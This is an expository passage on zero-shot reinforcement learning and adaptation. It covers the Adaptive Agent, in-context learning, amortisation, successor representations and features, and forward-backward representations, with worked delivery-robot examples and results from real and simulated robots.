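The least a system can do with a new task is *compute its output* by applying a fixed function to its current input. If the robot's policy takes the delivery point as an input, the robot handles a new delivery point by giving the policy new coordinates. Systems that use forward-backward representations, a learned code for the states that different policies will reach, work similarly. They convert a new reward into a short list of numbers and pass it to a policy they have already trained.

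Sometimes the current input isn't enough, and the system has to *infer its situation*. For example, it needs two camera frames to tell which way a trolley is rolling. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe two common solutions: feeding the network its last few observations together, or using a recurrent network, whose internal state carries information forward. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) deals with a context that the agent cannot observe directly and that stays the same throughout an episode, as the slipperiness of a floor might.

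A system can also *use memory or context*. The robot finds that the post room is behind the canteen, stores the location and uses it on the next delivery. A language model does something similar when it uses examples that a user puts in its prompt. This differs from inference only in degree. When the robot infers how slippery a floor is, it estimates a single number within a range it knows, whereas a memory can hold any number of unrelated facts about a building.

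A system that can *plan with a model* predicts the results of possible actions before it chooses one. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes an example. The user supplies an image of the desired result, and the system proposes many action sequences for a robot arm. For each sequence, a trained network predicts the features of the final camera image, and the system scores the sequence by how close those features are to the goal image's. It then samples new sequences that resemble the best ones. After several rounds, it executes only the first action of the best plan, then plans again. This can be slow. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), V-JEPA 2-AC, an earlier system of the same family, needs about 16 seconds per action, and planning with predicted images instead of features takes about four minutes per action.

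Finally, a system can *update its weights*. This is the most drastic response, but not always the most effective. Jeen trained several models on a small, poor dataset, then continued training them on a larger and more varied one. After 250,000 learning steps, they were no better than models trained from scratch on the larger dataset. When Jeen let pretrained models continue learning in the environment, none consistently improved on its starting performance after 250,000 steps of new experience.

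Of the ways a system can handle a new task, only updating its weights is clearly relearning. A robot that stores the location of the post room is learning online, but it needs no further training to do so. A planner may compute for a long time without learning anything.

### Zero-shot in the strict sense

A zero-shot system generally performs a new task with no further training on it. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) defines the term more strictly. Its zero-shot agent first learns about an environment without rewards, and can then solve any task there "instantly with no additional planning or learning".

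Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a formal definition. They consider a family of environments

$$\{(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, p_0, r, \gamma) \mid r \in \mathcal{R}\},$$

in which the states $\mathcal{S}$, actions $\mathcal{A}$, transition probabilities $p$, starting probabilities $p_0$ and discount factor $\gamma$ are fixed. Only the reward $r$ can change. For every reward in the test, the agent has to produce the best policy without fine-tuning (further training of its weights), explicit planning or substantial computation.

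They exclude fine-tuning and planning because both create policies that the learned representation doesn't already encode. Fine-tuning creates them using additional data from the test, while planning builds new behaviour from a separate structure, such as a model of the world. For example, a robot that stores only which rooms are next to each other has to construct each route.

This is a reasonable way to define a field, but it depends heavily on what "encode" means. Once the planning procedure is fixed, a world model determines a route to each delivery point just as a stored policy does. The two differ in how much computation remains when the parcel arrives. The ban on planning therefore makes sense as a limit on computation, since a planner that uses a finished model doesn't have to learn anything new.

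Di Ventura and colleagues admit that "substantial computation" is vague. As a reference point, they propose *instant extraction*, which means that the computation needed to obtain a policy must not grow with the number of behaviours the representation encodes. For example, a robot with a single policy that takes the delivery point as an input does the same calculation whether it can reach 50 places or 50,000. A robot that stores its policies separately and scores each one against the new reward needs a thousand times as many evaluations for 50,000 policies as for 50. The second robot isn't planning, because it only selects among existing behaviours, but its extraction isn't instant. Di Ventura and colleagues leave such methods in a "fuzzy region" and suggest ranking them by their distance from instant extraction.

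The agent also has to know the new reward. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) points out that zero-shot reinforcement learning assumes a fully specified reward function at test time. A robot that has to knock on doors to find out who ordered the parcel therefore doesn't meet the definition, even if it finds the right office quickly.

Other researchers use "zero-shot" much more loosely. The 2021 survey allows any change of context and lets the policy depend on everything the agent has observed so far, so an agent may adapt during the test as long as it isn't trained there. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports "zero-shot" control of robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, although the system plans before every action. In work on language models, the term usually describes the prompt. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with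 Attention* (2026) defines zero-shot prompting as instruction without examples. A request to translate a sentence into French is zero-shot in that sense, even if the model was trained on millions of translations.

These uses are all legitimate, but a result under one can't support a claim under another. V-JEPA 2-AC handles new surroundings by planning, which doesn't show that it could produce the right action in one step. A strict zero-shot agent can respond instantly to a new reward and still fail if the furniture around it is rearranged.

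### The Adaptive Agent

Learning is harder to distinguish from relearning when a system improves with practice while its weights stay fixed. The classic demonstration in reinforcement learning is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, from *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023).

AdA acts in XLand, a simulated 3D world that it views through a first-person camera. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and rules about what happens when certain objects meet. For instance, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube might replace them both. The agent can always read the goal, but some or all of the rules may be hidden. In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the room starts without a black cube. One pair of objects produces one, while another pair destroys objects the agent needs, and the agent has to find out which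 pair is which.

A trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the world resets, but the agent keeps its memory until the end of the episode. During training, an episode contained one to six trials of the same task, so the agent benefited from experimenting early and using the results later. Bauer and colleagues trained the main version for 100 billion steps, drawing on a pool of 25 billion tasks and favouring those at the edge of the agent's ability. Training took about five weeks on 64 specialised processors, including a week for a smaller "teacher" network that AdA imitated at first.

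They then froze the weights and tested the agent on 1,000 new tasks, giving it between one and 13 trials and counting only its score on the last. With more trials, it improved on over 80% of the tasks. The largest gain usually came between one trial and two. On the first trial it performed as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not made its first attempts worse.

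For comparison, 100 people practised on 23 tasks, then played 30 others that the team had designed by hand. Both the people and AdA improved with more trials, AdA about as steeply as the people or more so. The comparison is only approximate because the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. People could also solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand.

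How AdA adapted also depended on its training and memory. Agents trained on episodes of at most six trials stopped improving after 13 trials in the test. With up to 24 trials in training and a longer memory, they kept adapting in episodes of more than half an hour. A plain recurrent network failed to adapt, but did much better with attention, a mechanism for looking back at stored information.

None of AdA's test tasks had the same goal and rules as a training task, but the generated tasks all drew on the same few shapes, colours and relations, such as "near" and "hold". AdA was therefore recombining familiar parts, and it used its trials to discover which combination each task used.

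### Is this learning?

AdA's network computes the probability of an action as $\pi_\theta(a \mid o, h)$, where $o$ is what it observes, $h$ is its memory of the episode and $\theta$ is the fixed set of weights. Given the same two objects in trials one and three, it may act differently because $h$ has changed. If a policy is a map from observations to actions, AdA has a new policy. But a state has to contain everything needed to choose an action, including the useful part of $h$, so if a policy is a map from states to actions, the policy has stayed the same and the state has changed. Whittington and McCaffary preferred changing the state to changing the policy in their review of cognitive maps.

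Language models can also pick up a task from a few examples. A user can give a model three old room codes with their new versions and ask it to convert a fourth. The model answers from those examples with no change to its weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes this as an outer loop, in which training adjusts the weights over many tasks, and an inner loop, in which the model adapts to one task from examples. Harlow's monkeys, which formed learning sets, fit the same description.

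Most people would say that a monkey has learned something when it finds food under the left-hand object and chooses that object again. AdA likewise acquires information that training could not have supplied, because the hidden rules differ from task to task. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning satisfies the mathematical definition of learning. *Learning without training* (2025) reviews evidence about the mechanism, including studies in which transformers reproduce standard learning procedures, such as gradient descent, within their ordinary computation.

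Sceptics reply that the examples only help the model find an ability it acquired in training. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) recounts a finding in their favour, that the correctness of the answers in the examples matters less than expected. A model learning the task from those answers should do much worse when they are wrong. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) analysed models whose pretraining data come from a mixture of hidden tasks. They proved that such models can pick up these tasks efficiently from examples, but concluded that this is more about identifying the task than learning it.

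Identifying a task can still be a form of learning, though it needs very little data. Six well-chosen yes-or-no observations are enough to single out one of 50 known tasks, because $2^6 = 64$. So few are needed because training has already ruled out everything else. The dispute is therefore about tasks that weren't among the known ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether models can handle tasks they weren't trained on. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) shows why success isn't guaranteed. If a model trains on a fixed set of tasks, its best strategy for the training data is to treat every new context as one of them. A robot trained this way in fifty buildings would treat a fifty-first as one of those fifty. Yet in the experiments, the models first learned the average task, then came close to a general solution, and only later memorised the training tasks, so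 more training can replace a general method with memorisation.

*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) offers a theoretical analysis in which examples in the prompt can lead a model to tasks from pretraining, to similar tasks, and to tasks composed from them. De Wynter's many experiments, which control for memorisation and prompt wording, are less encouraging. As the number of examples grew, the choice of model and prompt style came to have little effect on accuracy, but accuracy varied between formally similar tasks. He concludes that the models rely on regularities in the prompt and have a limited ability to learn unseen tasks.

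AdA falls between these positions. It can't have memorised the test tasks, and it does discover new facts about them. But it discovered them within a range of possibilities fixed by XLand's designers, and it failed when it needed to use a tool in an unusual way. It adapts by learning online, without relearning, which is roughly what the theorists of cognitive maps wanted.

In-context learning is also temporary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares it to a loss of long-term memory, because the weights retain nothing from the examples. AdA also starts each episode with an empty memory. A robot that learned this way would have to find the post room again every morning unless it saved its notes. Changes to the weights last longer, but they can damage older abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

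### When preparation pays off

Training a system for five weeks so that it can solve a new puzzle in a few minutes makes sense only if the system will meet many puzzles. Spreading a one-off effort over many later uses is called *amortisation*, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out when it is worthwhile.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot's engineers spend 1,000,000 training steps in advance. Each new task then takes 1,000 steps instead of 50,000. After $n$ tasks, the totals are

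$$1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000\,n \quad \text{with preparation}, \qquad 50{,}000\,n \quad \text{without}.$$

Preparation takes 1,000,000 steps and saves 49,000 steps per task, so it breaks even after $1{,}000{,}000 / 49{,}000 \approx 20.4$ tasks. After 20 tasks, the prepared robot has used 1,020,000 steps, compared with 1,000,000 for the unprepared robot. After 21, the totals are 1,021,000 and 1,050,000. If the office closes after five tasks, the engineers will have used 1,005,000 steps on work that would have taken 250,000 without preparation.

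The tasks may also differ from those the engineers prepared for. Suppose that the robot always spends 1,000 steps trying what it knows and, if that fails, needs the full 50,000 to learn from scratch. If preparation helps with a share $q$ of the tasks, the average saving per task is $50{,}000\,q - 1{,}000$ steps:

| Share of tasks that preparation helps | Average saving per task | Preparation is ahead from |
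|---|---|---|
| 100% | 49,000 steps | the 21st task |
| 50% | 24,000 steps | the 42nd task |
| 10% | 4,000 steps | the 251st task |
| 2% | 0 steps | never |

Even this may overstate the saving from preparation, because it assumes that a poor fit doesn't slow later learning.

Training AdA took about 125 billion steps in advance, including the teacher's. If training a separate agent from scratch took ten million steps per task (again an invented figure), AdA would have to solve about 12,500 tasks before it saved any steps overall, a tiny fraction of the 25 billion tasks in its training pool.

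A fair comparison between systems has to count all the resources each one uses. In *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues examined systems in which a language model builds a library of functions so that it can reuse earlier reasoning. They found that many studies of these systems didn't correct for the difference in computation between the library system and the simpler method they compared it with. Without that correction, an improvement due to extra computation can be mistaken for a benefit of the library.

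Steps taken in advance and steps taken on the job may also deserve different weights. Jeen gives medicine, industrial control and driving as areas where learning by trial and error can be dangerous or expensive. If each step in a real office counts as ten steps in a simulator, and all the preparation takes place in the simulator, the prepared robot's total becomes $1{,}000{,}000 + 10{,}000\,n$, against $500{,}000\,n$ without preparation, so the prepared robot is ahead by the third task.

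## Representations that handle new rewards

Suppose the delivery robot stays in one building and only the destination of its parcels changes. If it has stored only the value of each place, it has to relearn those values. In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed storing how often the robot can expect to visit each place from each starting place. These expectations contain no rewards, so the robot can combine them with a reward later.

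### The successor representation

Write the rewards of all states as a list $r$ and their values as a list $v$. Let row $i$ of the matrix $T$ give the probabilities of the robot's next state when it leaves state $i$ under its policy. Bellman's equation then covers every state at once:

$$v = r + \gamma T v.$$

Moving the last term to the left gives $(I - \gamma T)\,v = r$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. Therefore

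$$v = (I - \gamma T)^{-1} r = S r, \qquad S = (I - \gamma T)^{-1}.$$

$S$ is the *successor representation*. Its meaning is easier to see when it is written as a sum,

$$S = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \cdots$$

Since $T^n$ gives the robot's likely positions after $n$ steps, $S_{ij}$ is the expected number of visits to state $j$ when the robot starts in state $i$, with later visits counting for less.

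Take three rooms in a chain. A leads to B, B leads to C, C leads back to itself, and $\gamma = 0.5$. A robot that starts in A is there once, reaches B one step later (which counts 0.5) and then stays in C for good, which counts $0.25 + 0.125 + \cdots = 0.5$. The whole table is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With a reward of 1 at C, $r = (0, 0, 1)$ and the values of A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 2. If somebody moves the reward to B, $r$ becomes $(0, 1, 0)$ and the values become 0.5, 1 and 0. The robot has to find out where the reward went, but $S$ stays the same and one multiplication does the rest. (Some researchers start counting at the next state, which leaves out the visit the robot is making now.)

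*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes how the robot can learn the table from experience, as it would learn values, without knowing $T$ or inverting a matrix. After each step from $s$ to $s'$, it adjusts row $s$ towards one visit to $s$ plus $\gamma$ times row $s'$. The calculation doesn't use rewards, so a rat wandering through a maze without food could fill in such a table and use it as soon as food appeared. This would explain Tolman's latent learners rather well.

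Carvalho and colleagues call $T$ a predictive model and $S$ a predictive representation. A predictive representation is fast for questions whose answers it stores and less flexible for others. If the door from B to C jams and the robot has to stay in B, only one row of $T$ changes. In $S$, the rows for A and B both change, because both included expected future visits to C. In a large building, one closed corridor can make thousands of entries in $S$ wrong. The table is also large, with 100 million entries for 10,000 places.

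### A fork in the corridor

The table has a worse problem even when every door stays open. $T$ describes where the robot goes *under its policy*, so $S$ does too.

Let a corridor fork into a left room and a right room, and let the robot stay in whichever room it enters. Suppose it always turned left while it learned $S$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, its row for the fork then contains one visit to the fork, one discounted visit to the left room ($0.5 + 0.25 + \cdots$) and none to the right room. When a reward of 1 per step appears in the right room, the value at the fork comes out as

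$$1 \times 0 + 1 \times 0 + 0 \times 1 = 0,$$

although a robot that turned right would collect a discounted total of 1.

This mistake may not matter if the robot is already at the fork. If it has visited the right-hand room before, it can compare the values of the two rooms, 0 and 2, and turn right. The mistake matters one decision earlier, at the entrance. Suppose the robot can either take the corridor to the fork or enter a side room with a reward of 0.2 per step, worth 0.4 in total. It picks the side room because its table gives the fork a value of zero.

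People can often solve problems of this kind. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, discuss an experiment in which volunteers learned a task with several stages of choices. The volunteers then found a large new reward at an end point they had avoided. Many changed their first choice, although they had never travelled from the start to the new reward. A successor representation learned under their old habits would have led them to repeat the old choice.

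Learning the table while wandering at random helps a little. The robot then expects to turn right half the time and gives the fork a value of 0.5, which is higher than the side room's value. But if the reward lay behind four forks in a row, with a dead end at each wrong turn, random wandering would reach it one time in sixteen, and the estimate would shrink accordingly. Piray and Daw point out that for any fixed policy, it is easy to construct a task on which the table fails. It fails because the best action now depends on the best actions later, and those depend on where the reward is.

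### The default representation

Piray and Daw's answer is to change the problem slightly. Building on work in control engineering by Emanuel Todorov, they give the agent a *default policy* $\pi^d$, such as turning each way with equal probability, and charge it a cost for departing from that policy. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With this cost included, and without discounting, the best value of a state is

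$$v^*(s) = r(s) + \log \sum_{s'} \pi^d(s' \mid s)\, e^{v^*(s')}.$$

The logarithm of an average of exponentials lies close to the largest of the values. If the left room gives a single reward of 0 and the right room a single reward of 5, the fork gets

$$\log\left(\tfrac12 e^0 + \tfrac12 e^5\right) \approx 4.3,$$

whereas plain random turning would give it 2.5. The best policy turns right 99.3% of the time. The missing 0.7 is almost entirely the price of departing from a fifty-fifty default.

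The advantage of this formula is that the logarithm disappears when both sides are exponentiated, and the equation becomes linear in $e^{v}$. For a task that ends at one of several possible goals, the solution is

$$e^{v^*} = M P\, e^{r},$$

where $r$ now lists the rewards at the goals and $P$ gives the chance of stepping from each other state into each goal. The matrix $M$ is the *default representation*. It measures how close the non-goal states are to one another under the default policy, taking into account the costs along the way. When a reward moves from one goal to another, only $r$ changes, and the equation gives the new best values even if the new route has nothing to do with the default.

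In Piray and Daw's simulations, a single $M$ for a 10-by-10 maze was enough to find the shortest path between any two places. The model also solved the task with the new reward at a neglected end point. If a wall is added, $M$ must be corrected, but this takes little computation when only a few states have lost an exit.

They also cite evidence from the brain. If grid cells reflected a successor representation of the animal's current habits, their firing patterns should change when the habits change. Derdikman and colleagues recorded grid cells in a maze of hairpin bends and in an open box where rats had learned to run the same hairpin route without walls. The firing patterns changed in the maze but not when the rats ran the route in the open box. This fits a default representation, though it would also fit any other map of space that doesn't depend on the animal's habits.

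The method assumes that each action reliably leads to the state the agent chose. Piray and Daw give an example where their extension to uncertain outcomes fails. One choice leads to a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing 10 points, and the other leads to a state with a higher expected value. The model picks the gamble because it first solves the problem as if it could choose to win. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which develops the idea for artificial agents, also assumes that every state except the goals has a negative reward, and that the agent knows the transition probabilities when it computes values for new goals. A delivery robot could work under those conditions, but people opening and closing doors might make them harder to meet.

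### Successor features

A robot with cameras will never see exactly the same image twice, so it can't keep a row for every state. *Successor features*, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, replace the count of visits to each state with a running total of a few features. Di Ventura and colleagues set out the mathematics. Let $\phi(s)$ be a list of $d$ numbers that describes a state, and suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of them,

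$$r(s) = \phi(s)^\top w.$$

For a policy $\pi$, the successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the discounted totals of each feature that the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The value of the action is then

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w.$$

A new reward is a new list of weights $w$. If the features were one yes-or-no entry per state, this would be the successor representation again.

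So far the totals still depend on a policy. Barreto and colleagues dealt with this by storing several policies and using *generalised policy improvement*: for the current task, the robot scores every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score. Suppose the features are parcels delivered to the canteen and parcels delivered to the post room. At a junction, the best action under the robot's canteen policy has the totals (0.9, 0.2), and the best under its post-room policy has (0.1, 0.8). Today a canteen parcel is worth 1 and a post-room parcel 2, so the scores are

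$$0.9 + 2 \times 0.2 = 1.3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 + 2 \times 0.8 = 1.7.$$

The robot heads for the post room. At the next junction it compares the policies' totals again and may switch, so its route can be better than either policy would produce alone. If the totals are accurate, its route is never worse than the best stored policy's. A library with one policy for each direction would remove the problem at the fork.

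Di Ventura and colleagues prove a bound on how far such a robot can fall short of the best possible behaviour. The shortfall can come from a new task that is unlike every task in the library, a reward that isn't a weighted sum of the features, or errors in the learned totals. *Universal successor features* replace the library with a single network, $\psi(s,a,w)$, that covers all the policies, each labelled by the weights $w$ for which it is best. This avoids searching through stored policies but gives the network much more to learn. When Di Ventura and colleagues computed the errors exactly in a simulated building with four rooms and 104 states, the methods had comparable total errors, but from different sources.

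Much depends on the choice of features. Touati and colleagues give a neat example with rooms arranged in a circle. One feature per room would work, but two are enough for any number of rooms $n$:

$$\phi(s) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi s}{n},\ \sin\frac{2\pi s}{n}\right).$$

A weighted sum of these can peak at any room and fall steadily on both sides, so a robot that moves toward higher values takes the shortest way round to that room.

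The coordinates that made navigation by subtraction easy work badly for new rewards. A weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ keeps growing in one direction, so it can't peak in the middle of a room. In a simulated maze, successor features built on such coordinates failed, although the coordinates describe the robot's position perfectly. The usefulness of a code therefore depends on how actions are computed from it.

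### Forward-backward representations

It would be better to learn the features and the totals together, from a single objective. Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed a way to do this in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021). Their *forward-backward representation* compresses the table of expected visits. For 10,000 places, it replaces the table's 100 million entries with two lists of 50 numbers per place, or a million numbers in total.

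One network, the forward function $F(s,a,z)$, describes where the robot is likely to go after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The other, the backward function $B(s')$, describes a state as a possible destination. Both produce lists of $d$ numbers, and $z$ is another list of that length, the *task vector*, which labels a policy. Training works as follows:

1. The system receives a dataset of steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, without rewards.
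2. It draws a task vector $z$ at random. This vector defines a policy, which in each state takes the action with the highest score $F(s,a,z)^\top z$.
3. It adjusts $F$ and $B$ so that their product predicts the discounted visits to each state $s'$ under that policy, $$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s'),$$ where $\rho(s')$ is how common $s'$ is in the data. As with the successor representation, the visits expected now have to agree with those expected one step later.
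4. It repeats this for many steps and many task vectors.

When a reward finally arrives, the system turns it into a task vector by averaging the backward descriptions of states, weighted by their rewards:

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[r(s)\,B(s)\right].$$

Then it acts with the policy labelled $z_r$. No weights change.

In the fork example, suppose the data's only destinations are the two end rooms, which appear equally often, with $B(\text{left}) = (1, 0)$ and $B(\text{right}) = (0, 1)$. Counting from the next step with $\gamma = 0.5$, a left turn leads to $1 + 0.5 + \cdots = 2$ discounted visits to the left room, so $F$ for turning left has to be $(4, 0)$, since $4 \times 1 \times \tfrac12 = 2$. For turning right, it is $(0, 4)$. A reward of 1 in the right room gives the task vector $z_r = (0, 0.5)$, so the left turn scores 0 and the right turn scores 2. Moving the reward to the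 left room changes the task vector to $(0.5, 0)$ and reverses the scores.

In this example, $F$ doesn't need $z$ because there are no further choices after the fork. In a real building, the visits that follow a left turn depend on what the robot does at later junctions, which depends on its task, so $F$ needs $z$.

The method avoids the successor representation's problem because it uses the task vector both to select a policy and to compute the values of that policy's actions. The value of an action under the policy $\pi_{z_r}$ is the sum of the predicted visits, each multiplied by its reward, which equals $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$. The policy chooses its actions by this same score, so it always takes the action that is best by its own values, and Bellman showed that such a policy is optimal. If the two functions predict visits only approximately, the 2021 proof bounds the loss in terms of the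 size of the error.

One representation covers all rewards in theory, but in practice $d$ is finite. Touati and colleagues acknowledge that the policies are then exactly optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the $d$ numbers in $B$. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. With fewer dimensions, the predicted values are always arbitrarily wrong for some rewards.

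That is not necessarily a serious problem, since most possible rewards are of no interest to anyone. A reward for standing on alternate floor tiles is hard to compress, while a reward for being near the canteen is easy. Touati and colleagues also explain why long-run visits suit compression. One step changes a robot's position very little, so a table of single steps contains hardly any broad pattern. Over many steps, the differences between neighbouring starting points fade and the large-scale layout remains.

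### The tests of 2023

Touati and colleagues made the first broad comparison of these methods, using four simulated environments: a maze with 20 goals, a two-legged walker, a running "cheetah" and a four-legged robot. They tested 13 tasks. The maze counted as one, and the other 12 were movements such as standing, walking, running, jumping and flipping. Three programs collected the training data by exploring the environments without regard to these tasks. The researchers compared forward-backward representations with ten versions of successor features, each of which learned the basic features in a different way. Each method learned a new task from 10,000 states labelled with their rewards, except in the maze, where it received the goal directly.

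For comparison, the team trained TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning method, separately for every task on the same data with the rewards included. Forward-backward representations reached 81% of its performance on average, and 85% with the best of the three datasets. Successor features came second, at 74%, when they used Laplacian eigenfunctions as the basic features. These are smooth patterns over the environment, and the sines and cosines on the circle are the simplest case. The other feature-learning methods were erratic. Even random features did well on the four-legged robot, which suggests that some tasks weren't very demanding.

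All of these environments were small and deterministic, and the datasets came from programs designed to explore widely. The result showed that, under favourable conditions, one round of training without rewards can perform nearly as well as separate training for each task. Later work has mostly studied less favourable conditions.

### Poor data and unstable training

Forward-backward representations tend to overestimate the value of actions that never occur in the dataset, since nothing in the data contradicts a high estimate. As Jeen made the dataset smaller and less varied, the predicted values rose while actual performance was poor. In one experiment, he removed every leftward movement from a maze dataset. The standard method couldn't reach either of two goals after a million learning steps. A "conservative" version, which lowers its estimates for actions missing from the data, reached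 both by combining the remaining movements.

Jeen also tested robots with noisy or flickering sensors. Noise in the input to $B$ makes the system misidentify the task, and noise in the input to $F$ and the policy makes it misidentify its own state. To address this, he gives these components a memory of recent observations.

Zheng and colleagues found that $F$ is hard to train even with perfect data, because it has to predict the visits of a policy that $F$ itself defines, so the target changes as $F$ learns. The standard proof that reinforcement learning converges doesn't apply here, and whether this training converges is an open problem. In a toy world with three states and three actions, the standard method still had an error of about 0.04 in its predicted visit ratios after 100,000 training steps.

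Their alternative, *one-step FB*, predicts which states will be visited by only one policy, the one that produced the data, and then chooses the actions that look best by those predictions. In the toy world, its errors fell to a ten-millionth or less. In larger simulations, the benefits were uneven. It scored higher than the standard method on a four-legged robot (645 against 246) and the cheetah (378 against 271), but slightly lower on the walker (379 against 400). On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, one-step FB scored 3 and the standard method 2, while another method, which learns distances between states, scored 30.

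One-step FB depends on a fixed policy, as the successor representation does, so a robot trained with it on data from a left-turning predecessor could again misjudge the fork from the entrance. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may be suboptimal when a task needs several rounds of improvement. One-step FB often performs better anyway, which suggests that, on these benchmarks, stable training on varied data helps more than a guarantee that holds only for a perfect representation.

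### A humanoid robot

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) moved forward-backward representations from simulation to a real robot, the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. They trained a controller in thousands of simulations at once, randomly varying masses, friction and sensor noise, and then ran it on the robot without further training. During training, they used 40 recordings of human motion, each several minutes long, to steer the robot towards humanlike movement.

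Task vectors can express several kinds of instruction. To reach a target pose, the system uses the backward description of that pose. To imitate a movement, it uses a changing sequence of vectors computed from the next few poses. For a reward, it uses the weighted average described above. The real robot followed dances, moved between poses, crouched and sat on command. When the team pulled it to the ground, it stood up and returned to its pose.

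Rewards were the hardest kind of instruction. In simulation, the deployable controller did 2.5% worse at imitating movements, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse on reward tasks than an idealised version with full information about its body and no random changes to the physics. Li and colleagues attribute the gap on reward tasks partly to rewards that are given rarely and so penalise small mistakes. The reward tests on the real robot were demonstrations of selected tasks without success rates, so it is hard to say how reliably the controller performs them.

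When the team attached a 4 kg weight to the robot's torso, the original task vector for standing on one leg led to a collision within five seconds. They then searched for a better vector by testing many candidates, and the robot kept its balance for more than 15 seconds. The network's weights stayed fixed, but the search was still a form of online learning because it used new experience with the changed body. It was fairly efficient, since the system only had to find a new vector for skills it already had.

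### Changed dynamics and meta-learning

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, showed that these methods can fail badly when the environment varies as well as the reward. They tested the methods in a grid of coloured cells that can be rearranged. Systems trained without rewards could adapt to any new reward when the arrangement was fixed, but they failed when training included several arrangements, because they learned a single average behaviour that suited none of them.

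The remedy is a further network that watches the recent history of states and actions and works out which environment it is in. The policy receives this estimate as part of its state. Grigsby and colleagues tried it on a simulated G1 humanoid with varying wind and gravity, where the measure is the average error in joint position:

| Training | Familiar conditions | Conditions outside the training range |
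|---|---|---|
| Without wind or gravity changes | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| With changes, no estimate of the environment | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| With changes and an estimate | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Varied training made the robot more robust in unfamiliar conditions but worse in familiar ones. Using the estimate restored most of the lost performance in familiar conditions.

They then combined this with *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains a system on many rewarded tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from experience. The Adaptive Agent was trained this way. The combined system, MetaBFM, has one policy with adjustable settings. It can follow rewards as it learned to on its training tasks, explore, or infer a task vector from the rewards it has found so far.

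Grigsby and colleagues trained simulated walkers with 10,000 combinations of body shape, joints and friction, rewarding them only for walking forwards. On new bodies with the same reward, the reward-following setting performed about as well as ordinary meta-learning, and the setting that inferred a task vector did noticeably worse. When the reward was instead for walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch, ordinary meta-learning failed to follow it, while the task-vector setting kept improving over many attempts.

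This improvement takes time. In a simpler task, where an agent had to reach goals in an area with no training goals, performance was still rising after 20 attempts. An agent can use a task vector quickly once it knows the reward, but learning the reward online can take a lot of experience.

On a set of robot-arm tasks, MetaBFM matched ordinary meta-learning on the 45 it had trained on but failed on all five held-out tasks in both settings. It did learn to move the arm to new target positions in all 50 environments, but it had already visited those positions while exploring, so it could handle these new goals by reusing behaviour it already had.

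### New rewards as new combinations

In one respect, these methods fit the definition of systematic generalisation very well. The features are the parts, the weights combine them, and a new reward is a new combination. The formula for the task vector even guarantees that adding two rewards adds their vectors:

$$z_{r_1 + r_2} = z_{r_1} + z_{r_2}.$$

Li and colleagues used this on the real humanoid. They added a reward for walking backwards to a reward for raising the arms, and the robot did both.

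But many combinations aren't sums. Suppose the delivery robot has one feature for being in the canteen and another for carrying a parcel, and should be rewarded only when both are true. No weighted sum of the two features produces this reward, because if neither fact alone earns anything, both weights must be zero, and then the two together earn nothing either. The robot needs a third feature for the conjunction. With 20 yes-or-no facts there are more than a million conjunctions, so the number of features can grow as fast as the number of combinations, which a systematic learner is supposed to avoid. "Fetch cup" is a conjunction of this kind. A forward-backward representation might learn the right feature if it matters for predicting visits, but nothing in the method builds it from "fetch" and "cup".

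The experiments also don't show whether the systems recombine parts or have already trained on something close to each new task. A forward-backward representation is trained on random task vectors drawn from the whole space, so a "new" reward may well correspond to a vector close to one it has trained on many times. In the grid of twelve commands, the experimenters knew which combinations were missing from training. Most tests of zero-shot reinforcement learning have no known omissions of this kind, only rewards that nobody named during training. The crouching walkers come closer, because the rewarded part of their training contained only walking, but the unrewarded part could still have included other movements.

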